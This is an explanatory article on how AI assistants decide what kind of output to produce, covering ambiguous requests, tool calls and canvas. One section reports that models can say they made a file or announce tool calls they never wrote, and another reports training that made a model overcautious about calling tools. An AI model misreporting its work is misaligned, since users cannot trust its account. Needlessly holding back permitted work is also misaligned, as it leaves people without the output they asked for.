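# When an AI system must be told what kind of output to produce

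## Requests that do not say what kind of output is wanted

AI chat assistants can return text, pictures, sound, finished files, and changes to a document the user has open. Users often name the thing they want but not the form it should take. Suppose a parent writes to an assistant, "A poster for our school bake sale on Saturday". The assistant could write wording for the parent to paste into a design program, generate an image, build a printable file, or give design advice, such as making the date large and using few words. All four are sensible replies, but a parent who wanted one of them may have little use for the other three.

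An *output type* is the kind of thing a system returns, such as chat text, an image, a file, a table, or a change to the user's own document. When a request does not determine the output type, the system has to choose one, often without the user noticing that there was a choice.

### Four choices in one

An output type combines four choices. The *medium* is text, image, audio or video. The *container* is where the output arrives, such as a chat reply, a file to download or a page in an editor. The *structure* is how the content is arranged, such as prose, a table or JSON (a text format with labelled fields that other programs can read). The *act* is what the system does about the job, mainly whether it advises the user or does the work.

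A request can leave open the type of output, where it should go, its format, and what the assistant should do, and these can vary separately. A price list for cakes is text whether it is in the chat or in a spreadsheet file, and within the chat it can be a sentence or a table. What the assistant should do is the easiest of these to overlook. Someone who types "Can the date on this poster be bigger?" into an assistant inside a document editor may want to know whether it is possible, to be told how to do it, or to have the assistant do it.

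Unlike the scheme above, *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) counts "document" as a separate medium beside text, image, audio and video. The paper presents a benchmark (a standard test) of 893 requests that call for particular media. Its documents include PDFs and spreadsheets but also plain .txt files, which under the scheme above are just text in another container. Counting documents separately has some merit, since a person who asked for a file and got the same words in the chat did not get what they asked for. Under the benchmark's rules for mixed outputs, a PDF with diagrams counts only as a document. Text counts only where the request calls for text in its own right, so "Here is your poster" above a picture does not turn the reply into text plus image.

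### Ambiguous requests and underspecified ones

An *ambiguous request* can be read in two or more distinct ways. "Draw me a table for the bake sale" could mean a picture of a table covered in cakes or a grid of names and prices. An *underspecified request* leaves out information needed to determine what would satisfy the user. The earlier bake-sale message is underspecified because it has no verb, and "write", "draw", "make" and "help me with" would all fit, though nothing in it has a double meaning.

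Linguistics distinguishes ambiguous sentences from underspecified ones. *Investigations into Semantic Underspecification in Language Models* (Wildenburg, 2023) illustrates ambiguity with "I saw the man with the telescope", where either person may have the telescope. "We will meet there" is underspecified because a listener has to know who "we" are and where "there" is, but the sentence has only one reading once they do.

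Usage in AI research is looser, and different papers can put the same request in different categories. *AmbiNLG* (Niwa and Iso, 2024) uses "ambiguity" for six things that writing instructions leave open: background, theme, outline, length, style and keywords. All six presuppose that the answer will be text. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a request ambiguous if it is unclear which problem the user means to pose, and underspecified if the problem is clear but a fact needed to solve it is missing. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks, similarly reserves "underspecification" for requests that nobody could fulfil without the missing information. By either of the last two definitions, the bake-sale message seems more ambiguous than underspecified, because the parent's intention is missing and each of the four outputs could be a complete answer.

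The linguistic version is more useful for output types because it separates requests that contain a visible sign of doubt from requests that do not. Huang and colleagues explain that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its words, but nothing in the wording marks an omission, so a model can fill the gap with an assumed value and continue confidently. Their tests concern missing facts in mathematics, logic, biology and medicine, but a missing output type is at least as easy to overlook.

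They also define underspecification exactly. A problem consists of variables (some with known values), rules that connect them, and a target to find. The problem is underspecified if the rules and known values allow more than one value for the target. Its degree of underspecification, *k*, is the smallest number of further variables whose values would settle the target, whatever those values are.

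The bake-sale message fits this scheme fairly well. The four outputs are the possible targets, and act, medium and container are the unknown variables, with the printable file treated as a picture in a file. The wording and the advice differ only in act, the wording and the image only in medium, and the image and the file only in container. No two of these variables are enough to distinguish all four outputs, so *k* is 3. A parent may need to supply less than that, since "as a file, please" is enough by itself. The scheme also overstates the work involved because it allows only one variable per question, whereas a person would ask, "Wording, picture, file or advice?"

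### Why people leave the output type out

Speakers normally save effort by omitting what listeners can infer from the situation, and listeners are good at inferring it. The same bake-sale sentence from a parent would probably get a drawing from the art teacher and a stack of printouts from the school office.

A chat assistant has much less context. According to Huang (2025), *Who won the last elections?*, it may have the date, a rough location, earlier messages in the same chat and, in some products, memories of previous chats. Huang asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, "When did we become a unified country?", and the model answered for the United States without first establishing who "we" were. That reply followed a *default*, which is what a system does when the request leaves something unspecified. Output types also have defaults, and the usual one in a chat window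 is chat text.

Context can also remove the problem. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) concerns agents, systems that carry out actions on a user's behalf. It defines a request as underspecified when the words and context together do not fix one intended sequence of actions, so the same words can be underspecified in one place and clear in another. The bake-sale message has an obvious answer if it is typed into an app that only makes images. It leaves even more open for an agent with access to the parent's email and printer than it does in a chat. A wrong guess by the agent also does more harm, because the parent cannot unsend an email the way they can skip an unwanted paragraph.

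### How a system produces something other than text

A language model writes text one *token* (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text so far. This process produces chat text directly, but a system needs an additional mechanism to produce a picture.

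One arrangement is a *tool call*, a structured message that a language model writes to run other software. In one experiment, Patel and colleagues gave three models a tool named image_gen, which took a single piece of free text. When a model wrote a call to this tool, the surrounding software passed the text to a separate image generator and returned the picture to the model, which could then continue its reply. If the model never wrote the call, no picture appeared. The other arrangement is *native image generation*, in which the model that writes the text also generates the image itself.

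With either arrangement, something has to *trigger*, or start, the production of the picture. A system *undertriggers* when it fails to produce an output type the user wanted, and *overtriggers* when it produces one the user did not want.

Developers can influence the choice before the user types anything. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the developer gives the model ahead of the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. A print shop might use one to instruct its assistant to deliver every poster as a PDF. An *output setting* is a parameter outside the prompt that a developer or user can set to permit or force an output type. In *constrained decoding*, software blocks every token that would break a required format at each step of generation. This can ensure that the price list comes out as JSON, but it can't establish whether the parent wanted a price list.

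### Misread requests, refusals and missing capabilities

If the parent wanted a picture but got three paragraphs of text, the assistant may have misread the request and written text when it could have made the picture. It may have refused, perhaps because the parent had attached a photograph of somebody's child and a safety rule prohibited using it. Or it may have had no means of making pictures. The parent sees text in all three cases, but rewording the message only helps with a misreading. A refusal calls for different content, and a missing capability calls for a different product or setting.

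Research on why models fail to comply distinguishes incomplete requests from unsupported ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, credits earlier work by Brahman and colleagues with extending the subject beyond unsafe requests to these and other kinds.

A developer can often tell which cause was responsible. Google's *FinishReason*, a list of codes that tell a developer's program why a Gemini model stopped generating, has separate codes for an expected image that the model did not generate, an image blocked on safety grounds, and a tool call made when the developer had enabled no tools. The user learns about these only if the developer's app passes them on. The codes do not always identify the cause, however. Google's *Gemini image generation limitations* warns that an ambiguous prompt may produce text and no image. It also says that a potentially unsafe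 request may get a written reply that the model cannot create unsafe images, and that this reply carries STOP, the code for a model that finished successfully. A program that reads only the code cannot distinguish this refusal from a normal answer.

Tests of how well models choose a kind of output can also mislead when the models cannot produce some kinds. In their main test, Patel and colleagues reached five models through programming interfaces, with no tools or system prompt, and the models returned only about a quarter of the media that the requests called for. Only one of the five, GPT-5.4, could output images natively, and none could output audio or video. The share rose to 71% when the researchers gave three models tools for images, audio and video, even though they provided none for documents. Two of those three models were newer, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but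 the size of the increase suggests that much of the original shortfall had little to do with understanding the request.

Some replies make it hard to tell which cause is responsible. An assistant that cannot draw may describe in detail the poster it would have drawn, without saying that it cannot draw. Patel and colleagues instructed the model that checked their results to give no credit for a description or a refusal, since neither is an image.

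### What the user may get

When a request does not say what type of output is wanted, the system may produce the right type, the wrong type without warning, or several types at once. It may also ask a *clarifying question*, which is a question asked before doing the work to find out what the user wants.

An assistant can also guess and tell the user what it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) looks at deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, and sorts their responses to incomplete requests into three groups: the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The groups reflect whether the agent noticed the gap, not whether it produced what the user wanted. An assistant that never noticed the gap in the bake-sale message may still produce the picture the parent had in mind, because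 its default happened to match. Stating the assumption helps when the guess is wrong. If the assistant says "I've written the wording; say so if you wanted an image", the parent only has to send one more message. A parent who receives three paragraphs without that remark may believe that the assistant cannot make images.

A system can return several types of output at once. This might work for a poster, since many parents would like to have both wording and a picture, but it takes longer and leaves the user more to sort through. Some requests do call for several types, and when they do, the common failure is to deliver only some of them. One request in Patel and colleagues' benchmark asks for a list of cookie ingredients and a tutorial video. For every model they tested, the percentage of replies containing all the wanted media was lower than the average percentage of wanted media supplied,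 so some replies contained one wanted item but lacked another.

A model may also produce an image when the user wanted text. A parent who wanted wording and got a picture of a poster cannot correct the spelling of "Saturday" without starting again. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that both interpret and generate images, includes a catalogue of failures. It lists "mode confusion" as one symptom of irrelevant images, meaning that a model treats a purely textual question as a request to draw. Some plain factual questions produced pictures. Elsewhere in the catalogue, a physics problem that mentioned a coin produced a drawing of a coin instead of the calculation it needed. These examples show that models sometimes draw when they shouldn't, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary chat, because the benchmark tests whether drawing helps a model to answer, and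 in many of its runs the researchers told the models to draw first.

Patel and colleagues did not count unwanted text as an error. They found that their five models rarely returned any other medium that the request had not called for, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because four of the five could not natively produce pictures.

An image can be the wrong output even when the user has plainly asked for one. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a request to draw the path through a maze that has no path. The correct reply is text alone, explaining that the maze has no solution, but models drew a route through the wall. Reminding the models that they could refuse made them decline more of the impossible requests, but it also made them less accurate at editing images when the request was possible.

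## Which words tell a system what to produce

Most requests contain some evidence about the output type, even if they never name it. This evidence comes from the verb, the nouns and the surrounding conversation.

### Verbs

Different verbs settle different parts of the choice. "Write" and "draw" usually settle the medium. "Suggest" and "fix" settle whether the system should give advice or produce finished work. "Edit" also implies starting from something that already exists. "Make" and "create" rule out advice but leave the medium open, because the thing to be made could be a poster, a price list or a spreadsheet.

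OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers who add an image tool to their products, recommends using words like "draw" or "edit". For requests that involve two pictures, it suggests something like "edit the first image by adding this element from the second image" instead of "combine" or "merge". OpenAI gives no reason, but the replacement is more specific. "Combine my poster with this photo of cakes" could mean putting the two side by side, using the photo as a background, or cutting out one cake and placing it on the poster. "Edit the poster by adding the chocolate cake from the photo" makes clear which picture to start from and what to take from the other.

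OpenAI publishes no measurements with this advice, and "draw" is not the only wording that works. One of the guide's sample requests begins "Generate an image of", where the noun "image" specifies the kind of output. A developer who always wants a picture can force one with an output setting.

Verbs can also mislead. "Draw up a rota for the cake stall" is a request for text, while "Write 'Saturday' across the top" is a request to change the picture if the conversation is about a poster image. People rarely misread either request because they read the verb together with its object.

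The verb matters just as much to whether a system advises or acts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's current Claude models, warns that Claude will sometimes respond to "can you suggest some changes" with suggestions even if the user meant it to make the changes. The guide's less effective example is "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" (a function is a named piece of a program). The more effective version is "Change this function to improve its performance." Another effective example, "Make these edits to the authentication flow", works only if somebody has already described the edits in the conversation.

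How often Claude stops at suggestions is unclear, because the warning uses "sometimes" but the first example is labeled as one where Claude "will only suggest". The two examples also differ in both form and verb, since the first is a question with "suggest" and the second is a command with "change". The verb probably matters more. An assistant that responds to "suggest" with suggestions has followed the request as worded, and a human colleague might well do the same. Developers can also shift this default in either direction with a system prompt.

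### Why "Can you draw a poster?" is a question about ability

"Can you draw a poster?" is literally a question about whether the assistant is able to draw one. "Yes" fully answers that question but doesn't help a parent who wants a poster. The sentence is an *indirect speech act*, in which a speaker does one thing (here, making a request) by doing another (asking a question).

Searle's philosophical essay *Indirect speech acts* (1979, first published in 1975) describes cases where speakers mean what they say and also something more. For example, someone who says "I want you to do it" is stating a wish but mainly making a request. The listener can work out the request from shared knowledge and the assumption that the speaker is being cooperative. If a parent asks a professional designer "Can you draw a poster?", both know that the designer can, so the question would be pointless unless the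 parent wanted a poster. Philosophers have disputed whether the parent performs two acts or only asks a question that functions as a request, but on either view the designer should start drawing.

Grammatical form is an incomplete guide to what a user wants. Perrault and Allen (1980), in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, noted that English has separate forms for assertions, requests to act and requests for information, but that the form does not fully determine which of these a speaker is making.

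In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, Clark (1979) measured how people respond to such sentences. Over five experiments, a caller telephoned 950 businesses in the San Francisco area, asked a short question and wrote down the reply. Most of the questions were literally yes-or-no questions but could also serve as requests for information. The table shows the replies to four of them. The caller asked shops the first two and bank clerks the last two. Some rows total less than 100% because a few replies fitted no category.

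| Question | Only "yes" or "no" | "Yes" or "no", plus the information | Only the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| "Can you tell me what the interest is on your regular savings account?" | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| "Are you able to tell me…?" (the same question about interest) | 4% | 30% | 64% |

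None of the clerks answered the "could you" or "can you" question with just "yes". "Are you able to" has the same literal meaning as "can you", yet the clerks were about twice as likely to answer it literally. Clark attributes this to convention, because English speakers routinely use "can you" to make requests and seldom use "are you able to" that way. Adding "please" to "can you" reduced literal answers from 16% to 8%, but only 12 clerks gave literal answers across the two wordings, so the difference could be chance.

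The replies to "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" show how strong convention can be. Seven of the 30 merchants answered the literal question before giving the time, and six of those seven said "yes" or something similar, which literally meant that they did mind.

In Clark's model of these replies, a listener answers the literal question with probability *q* and, having answered it, fulfils the request with probability *r*. A listener who skips the literal question always fulfils the request. A bare "yes" or "no" therefore has probability *q*(1 − *r*), an answer plus the information has *qr*, and the information alone has 1 − *q*. For "Do you close before seven tonight?", Clark estimated *q* at 0.72 and *r* at 0.81. The matching replies to "Can you draw a poster?" would be "Yes, I can", which leaves the parent without a poster; "Yes, here it is" with a poster attached;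 and a poster with no comment.

Clark also proposed that *q* rises when the answer to the literal question is not obvious to both people. "Can you tell me the square root of 10?" is just a polite request if the listener has a table of square roots open, but it is partly a real question if the listener is reading a newspaper. The evidence is mixed. When the caller asked liquor shops "Could you tell me" the closing time, 8% answered the literal question, compared with 16% when she asked the price of a bottle, but the difference was only marginally significant.

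If Clark is right, the point matters more for chat assistants than for bank clerks. Some assistants can make pictures and others can't, and a new user may not know which kind they have. "Can you draw a poster?" may then be a real question as well as a request. By producing the poster, the assistant answers the question and fulfills the request. A user who only wants to know what the assistant can do would do better to ask, "Are you able to make images?"

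Clark's subjects were people on the telephone in the 1970s, so the percentages don't apply to language models, but the analysis helps explain Anthropic's warning. Clark observed that a sentence can have a chain of more than two meanings, each conveyed through the one before. "Can you suggest some changes?" is literally a question about ability, conventionally a request for suggestions, and perhaps also a request to make the changes. When Claude replies with suggestions, it responds to the second meaning and misses the third, which is the one the user intended.

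### Nouns

A noun can specify the output type by itself if it names a medium or a container, such as "image", "PDF" or "spreadsheet". "Headline" and "caption" nearly always mean text. "Poster" is less clear because it names an object with wording, a layout and a physical form, and an assistant could supply any of these. "Card", "map" and "plan" are unclear for the same reason.

Nouns also give clues about what the user intends to do with the result. In Clark's last experiment, a caller asked restaurants about payment, changing little in the question except the noun. Of the restaurants that accepted Master Charge, a brand of credit card, 94% answered "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" with just a yes. When the question was "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?", only 10% of the restaurants that could answer yes said just that, and the rest told the caller which cards they took. Clark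 suggested that listeners infer the caller's plan from the noun. Somebody who names one card probably has only that card, so "yes" is enough, while somebody who asks about kinds of card probably needs the list.

An assistant could similarly infer from the word "flyer" that a parent needs a file for printing many copies. It would sometimes be wrong, since parents also post flyers in group chats, where an image is more convenient.

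A noun can mislead a system that responds to it alone and not to the whole request. This may be why a model drew a coin when given the physics problem.

### What people leave out when they ask for a chart

Chart software is a useful test case because researchers have collected people's requests and counted what they include in them. Every output is a chart, but the software still has to choose between bars, lines, points and other structures, which is a narrower choice than the one between text and a picture.

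Srinivasan, Nyapathy and colleagues (2021), in *Collecting and Characterizing Natural Language Utterances for Specifying Data Visualizations*, showed 102 volunteers up to ten charts each and asked what they would type into a program such as Tableau or Microsoft Power BI to produce each one. Of the 814 usable requests, 97% referred directly to a column of the data, for example with "mpg" for miles per gallon. The volunteers named the chart type in 339 requests, or 42%, and left the form to the software in the rest.

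People named the chart type in 47% of commands and 45% of terse keyword queries, but in only one of 114 questions. This makes sense because someone who asks "Have cars gotten lighter over time?" is thinking about cars and may have no particular chart in mind.

The overall figure of 42% is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. The volunteers could see the finished chart, so they knew which type they wanted. The researchers also discarded requests that were too incomplete to reproduce the chart. The instructions had an effect too in pilot sessions, where a prompt that asked for commands "to create the visualization" led most people to write "Create a", followed by a chart type. The researchers then varied the wording to avoid steering people.

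A request can still contain good evidence about the chart type without naming it. Srinivasan and colleagues trained simple statistical classifiers to predict, from a request's wording, which of the ten chart designs the volunteer had seen. The best were right 88% of the time, helped by some requests that did name the type. With only ten charts per dataset, a classifier could also learn which columns went with which chart, so accuracy on unfamiliar data might be much lower.

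Fixed rules about particular words fail easily. The researchers also tried NL4DV, a toolkit that turns written requests into charts partly by looking for keywords. It treated "relationship" as meaning a correlation and drew a scatter plot, even when the volunteer had been looking at a bar chart.

A system can interpret every word of a request sensibly and still have several charts to choose from. *NVBENCH 2.0* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Show the gross trend of comedy and action movies by year". In its table of films, "gross" could mean either local or worldwide takings, and either a bar chart or a line chart can show a trend, so there are four valid charts.

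The benchmark contains 7,878 requests with 24,076 valid charts, or about three per request. For each request, the researchers started with an unambiguous chart and made some of its details ambiguous. A logic program then found the charts that fitted the remaining details and a set of design rules, while a language model wrote a matching request. The chart type is ambiguous in only 5.4% of the requests. Because the researchers introduced the ambiguity themselves, that figure doesn't show how often real users leave the chart type open.

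Luo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for one to five charts per request. About 96% of its charts were valid, but they covered only 47% of the possible valid charts. Someone who wanted one of the missing charts would have received a valid chart, but not the one they wanted.

### The rest of the conversation

Earlier messages can supply what a request leaves out. In one of OpenAI's code samples, the user asks for an image of a cat hugging an otter and then writes "Now make it look realistic". The second message has a vague verb and no word for a picture, but "it" refers to the image. Of the 814 chart requests that Srinivasan and colleagues collected, 59 were spread over several messages. One person wrote "plot displacement by mpg" and then "color by origin", which only makes sense as a change to the first chart.

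This works only if the earlier material reaches the model. OpenAI's sample passes an identifier for the previous reply or for the image itself, and without one, "it" would refer to nothing. Even when the model has the picture, it may be unclear whether to edit it or start again. "Now make one for the summer fair" could mean a new poster or the same design with new details. By default, OpenAI's tool lets the model decide.

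A system can also apply earlier context to a request where it doesn't belong. Suppose the parent has just received a poster and writes "Give me three ideas for the slogan". They probably want three lines of text, but after the poster, the system could plausibly interpret this as a request for three more posters.

Clark measured how much one preceding sentence can change the way people interpret a question. A caller asked 100 liquor merchants whether a bottle of bourbon cost more than five dollars. When she first said she wanted to buy some bourbon, half of the merchants who gave a usable reply answered the yes-or-no question, and the rest just gave the price. When she first said she had five dollars to spend, two-thirds answered the yes-or-no question, but a third still skipped it.

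According to Anthropic, the formatting of a prompt may influence the formatting of Claude's answer, so a parent who pastes in a bulleted list of cakes may get bullet points back without asking for them.

### Five versions of the bake-sale message

A few extra words in the bake-sale message are enough to favour one reading over the others:

| Wording | Reading it favours | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
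| "Write the wording for a poster for our school bake sale on Saturday." | Text to paste into a design | Length and tone |
| "Draw a poster for our school bake sale on Saturday." | An image | Paper size and file format |
| "Make a one-page PDF poster for our school bake sale on Saturday." | A printable file | Whether to include pictures |
| "What should go on a poster for our school bake sale on Saturday?" | Design advice | Whether the parent also wants a draft |
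| "Can you make a poster for our school bake sale on Saturday?" | A finished poster | Whether it should be an image or a file |

These readings are judgements based on the conventions above, not on tests. The last version sounds the most natural but specifies the output the least. Convention makes a bare "yes" unlikely and "make" rules out advice, but the parent could still get an image when they needed a PDF. With "suggest" instead of "make", the parent could also get advice.

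## How a text model decides to call an image tool or open an editor

A text model decides whether to write a tool call during ordinary text generation, so the decision depends on everything in its context so far, most of which the parent never sees.

### From the message to the picture

The developer gives each tool a name, a plain-language description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema, which formally lists the inputs it accepts. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's software combines these definitions with the developer's instructions into one system prompt. The model therefore processes the image tool's description before it processes a user's request, such as "A poster for our school bake sale on Saturday".

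Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* attributes calls to the wrong tool to ambiguous tool descriptions, and recommends distinguishing tools by when to use them as well as by what they do. For example, "makes posters" could describe both an image tool and a PDF tool, so an assistant with both also needs to be told when to use each. Claude may never call a tool that shares a name with another or has too generic a schema.

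The model then writes either chat text or a call. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark about learning how tools behave by using them, represents a call as a pair ⟨*n*, *args*⟩, where *n* is the tool's name and *args* are the inputs, which have to fit the tool's specification. Models sometimes supply a value of the wrong type or invent an input that isn't in the schema. Anthropic offers a strict mode to prevent both errors.

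The main input to an image tool is a new prompt that the text model writes for the image model. In OpenAI's cat-and-otter sample, the rewritten prompt described both animals as "cute and friendly", which the user had not asked for. xAI's *Image Generation Tool*, a guide for developers using Grok models, says that Grok also picks the picture's proportions. A parent can therefore get a bad poster even when the text model was right to call the image tool, perhaps because the rewritten prompt left out "Saturday" or Grok chose a wide picture for a tall noticeboard. Both companies give the developer the rewritten prompt, which helps show whether the text model or the image model caused the mistake.

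A call to the image tool can fail for technical reasons. For example, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 doesn't support transparent backgrounds, so requesting one produces an error.

After the tool produces a picture, the app still has to decode it from a long string of characters and display it. OpenAI's sample program searches the reply for a finished image call and saves the picture if it finds one, but otherwise does nothing. If a developer copied that program unchanged, a parent whose request produced only text would see neither a poster nor the text.

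Files can involve one more step. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude to list the tools in its chat app, and the list included "create_file" and "present_files". The names suggest that Claude creates a file with one call and shows it to the user with another. If so, it could create a file but fail to show it.

### Announcing work that never happened

A model can write "I've made your poster as a PDF" without calling any tool. Good evidence on how often assistants falsely claim to have made a file is hard to find, but an experiment with other tools produced closely related evidence.

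In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told six models to reason about whether they needed a tool before deciding to use one. Two Llama models from Meta described their intention to call a tool but never wrote a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the smaller model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the larger one. Announcing a call is a milder fault than falsely claiming to have made one, and the tools handled tasks like arithmetic and looking up facts. Still, the experiment shows that a model's account of its tool use can differ from the calls it makes. The app records every call that runs, so it could check such a claim automatically, while the parent can only look for the file.

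### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT to open canvas

In October 2024 OpenAI added an editor called canvas to ChatGPT. It opened in a separate window, where the user and the model could work on the same piece of writing or code. Users could ask for it by name, but it also opened automatically when the model judged that it would help. This choice mostly affected where the output appeared, since the same blog post could go in the chat or in the editor.

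OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) describes deciding when to open the canvas editor as a key challenge. The company trained GPT-4o, its main model at the time, on synthetic examples, some derived from the outputs of another OpenAI model, o1-preview. It taught GPT-4o to open canvas for "Write a blog post about the history of coffee beans" and to stay in the chat for "Help me cook a new recipe for dinner". This makes sense because people usually revise a blog post, whereas a cook mostly needs to read the answer. These requests are easy to tell apart because the verb and noun in each suggest the same choice. "Help me with a speech for the bake-sale volunteers" is harder, and OpenAI does not explain how it decided which requests like that should open canvas.

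For writing, the company prioritized opening canvas when it was needed, and accepted that canvas would sometimes open when it shouldn't. For code, it deliberately biased the model against opening canvas, to avoid disrupting "power users".

OpenAI reported 83% for writing and 94% for coding, but the text does not define exactly what these percentages measure. If 83% is the share of suitable writing requests for which canvas opened, then the model missed about one in six, and the figure doesn't measure how often canvas opened unnecessarily. If it is the share of all decisions that were correct, it depends on the mix of test requests. In that case, a model that never opened canvas for code would also score 94% on a test where only 6% of the requests called for it. There is no reason to think that OpenAI's test had that mix, but the published figure is not enough to rule it out.

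The comparison is also hard to assess. OpenAI compared the trained model with GPT-4o without that training, given only written instructions about when to open canvas, but reports no scores for this baseline in the text. OpenAI acknowledges that the baseline's quality depended heavily on how the instructions were worded, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

Once canvas was open, the model had to choose between editing part of the document and rewriting all of it. OpenAI trained it to make targeted edits when the user had selected text and otherwise to favour a rewrite. A user who typed "fix the second paragraph" without selecting it could therefore have got changes throughout the document. OpenAI reported that the trained model did 18% better than the baseline on targeted edits, but did not give the underlying scores.

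### What replaced canvas

OpenAI removed canvas from its GPT-5.5 models on 28 May 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), but let paying users keep using it through older models for a limited time. Its replacements are writing blocks and code blocks, which are editable areas inside the chat reply.

ChatGPT still has to decide when to use a writing block. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may put a draft in one when the user is likely to revise or reuse the text, and suggests prompts such as "Draft a reply email to my manager." The coffee and recipe examples implied much the same test. A wrong guess matters less than it did with canvas, because an unwanted box in a reply is easier to ignore than an unwanted window.

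Some users wanted the canvas window. In the OpenAI forum thread *Canvas again*, one user argued that writing blocks preserve pieces of text, while canvas had preserved a whole project and its structure. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, gave no timeline for a successor. Since September 2026, OpenAI has offered some paying users Pages, documents they can edit with ChatGPT and other people, but the release notes describe these as something the user starts.

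In ordinary chat, the model now has a much broader choice of output than in 2024, when it had to decide whether to open one editor. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 with "Intelligent UI", which can combine text, visuals and interactive elements such as calculators in one reply. ChatGPT can choose the format automatically, so it may have to decide between a paragraph, a diagram and a working bill splitter. The release notes don't include figures for how often it chooses well.

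### How a small error rate produces many unwanted images

A system can make the right decision nearly every time and still produce a lot of unwanted pictures, because most requests don't call for one. Suppose that 5% of requests to an assistant want an image, that the assistant produces one for 95% of those, and that it wrongly produces one for 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented for illustration. Out of 10,000 requests:

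| | Requests | Assistant makes an image | Assistant makes no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants an image | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| User doesn't want an image | 9,500 | 190 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 665 | 9,335 |

The assistant makes 665 images, and 190 of them, or about 29%, are unwanted. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that want an image, *h* the share of those that get one, and *f* the share of other requests that get one anyway, the unwanted share of all images is

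(1 − *p*)*f* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The result depends heavily on *p*. If users wanted an image in 20% of requests, 8% of the same assistant's images would be unwanted. If they wanted one in 1% of requests, 68% would be unwanted. The same model could therefore seem to call the image tool appropriately in a design app and too often in a general chat app.

The problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. The assistant in the table makes the right decision for 97.85% of requests, but an assistant that never drew anything would be right for 95%.

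How much this matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If *M* is how bad it is to fail to make a wanted image and *F* is how bad it is to make an unwanted one, the assistant should draw when the probability that the user wants an image is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 20% if an unwanted image is a quarter as bad as a missing one. OpenAI's opposite biases for canvas fit this reasoning, since the company evidently thought that interrupting a programmer was worse than interrupting someone writing a blog post.

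*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports a test of Agaram, a small Tamil-language model, on the first messages that people had sent to a preview version. Only 19 messages needed a tool and 209 didn't, but the model made 176 unneeded calls. Even if it also made all 19 needed calls, 90% of its calls were unneeded.

On 60 prompts that people had written for testing, 12 of which needed a tool, the same model made all 12 needed calls and 42 unneeded ones. That means 78% of its calls were unneeded, a somewhat lower proportion than for the preview messages. The proportion was lower only because 20% of the test prompts needed a tool, compared with 8% of the preview messages. When no tool was needed, the model was slightly more likely to call one on the test prompts (88%) than on the preview messages (84%). A test set with an unrealistically high share of image requests would likewise make the proportion of unneeded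 image-tool calls look too low.

The developers reduced unneeded tool calls by adjusting the numbers the model computes while reading a prompt, along a direction that separates prompts that need a tool from those that don't. On the preview messages, unneeded calls fell from 176 to 126 and usable replies rose from 29 to 72. The model still made every needed call on the test prompts.

### Tests of when to call a tool

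Most tests of tool use have checked whether a model calls the right tool with the right inputs. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests the earlier decision of whether to call a tool at all. Its benchmark has 3,652 questions, and the model can respond to each by answering directly in text, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question or responding that it can't answer.

The researchers started with questions people had written for an existing benchmark and kept those that no model could answer without a tool, for instance because they needed live information. A direct answer was wrong for all of these questions and for the variants that a language model then wrote. In one variant, the user left out something the tool required, so the model being tested should ask for it. In another, the user wanted something related that the tool couldn't provide, so the model should admit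 that it couldn't help.

| Model | Chose the right behaviour | Called a tool when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.1% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2% | 23% |
| xLAM 8x22B | 48.3% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 26% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 64.3% | 22% |

A model that always gave the same kind of reply could have scored about 35%. The GPT figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, because the GPT models wrote free replies to a sample of 300 questions, while the researchers scored the other models by which of four prepared answers each gave the highest probability. All five models are now old. The kinds of error are probably more informative than the scores. Only the Llama models called tools almost regardless of the question. Qwen and xLAM were often right not to call a tool but then chose the wrong text reply, because they very rarely chose the one saying they couldn't answer.

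Ross and colleagues also showed that it is easy to overcorrect. When they trained a small model on examples of when to hold back, its score on When2Call rose from 47.8% to 67.8%, but it became too cautious, and its score on a standard test of calling tools correctly fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. A second method, which showed the model a good and a bad response to each question, raised the When2Call score to 69.1%, and the tool-calling score fell only to 54.0%. With a somewhat larger model, the second method improved both scores.

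These results apply only partly to the bake-sale message. The four behaviours are the right ones to compare, but every direct answer in *When2Call* is a mistake, whereas the parent could want just the wording for a poster. *When2Call* also tests follow-up questions about missing inputs, not about the kind of output the user wants. *DialogGen* (2024) came closer, with a benchmark that scored whether a system correctly chose between text and an image at each turn of a conversation.

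#### Whether models can tell when they need a tool

Sun and colleagues then asked why models make unnecessary tool calls. Their benchmark, When2Tool, includes tasks that range from very easy to impossible without a tool. One task might ask for the capital of France, and another for a fact about an invented country, which the model would have to look up.

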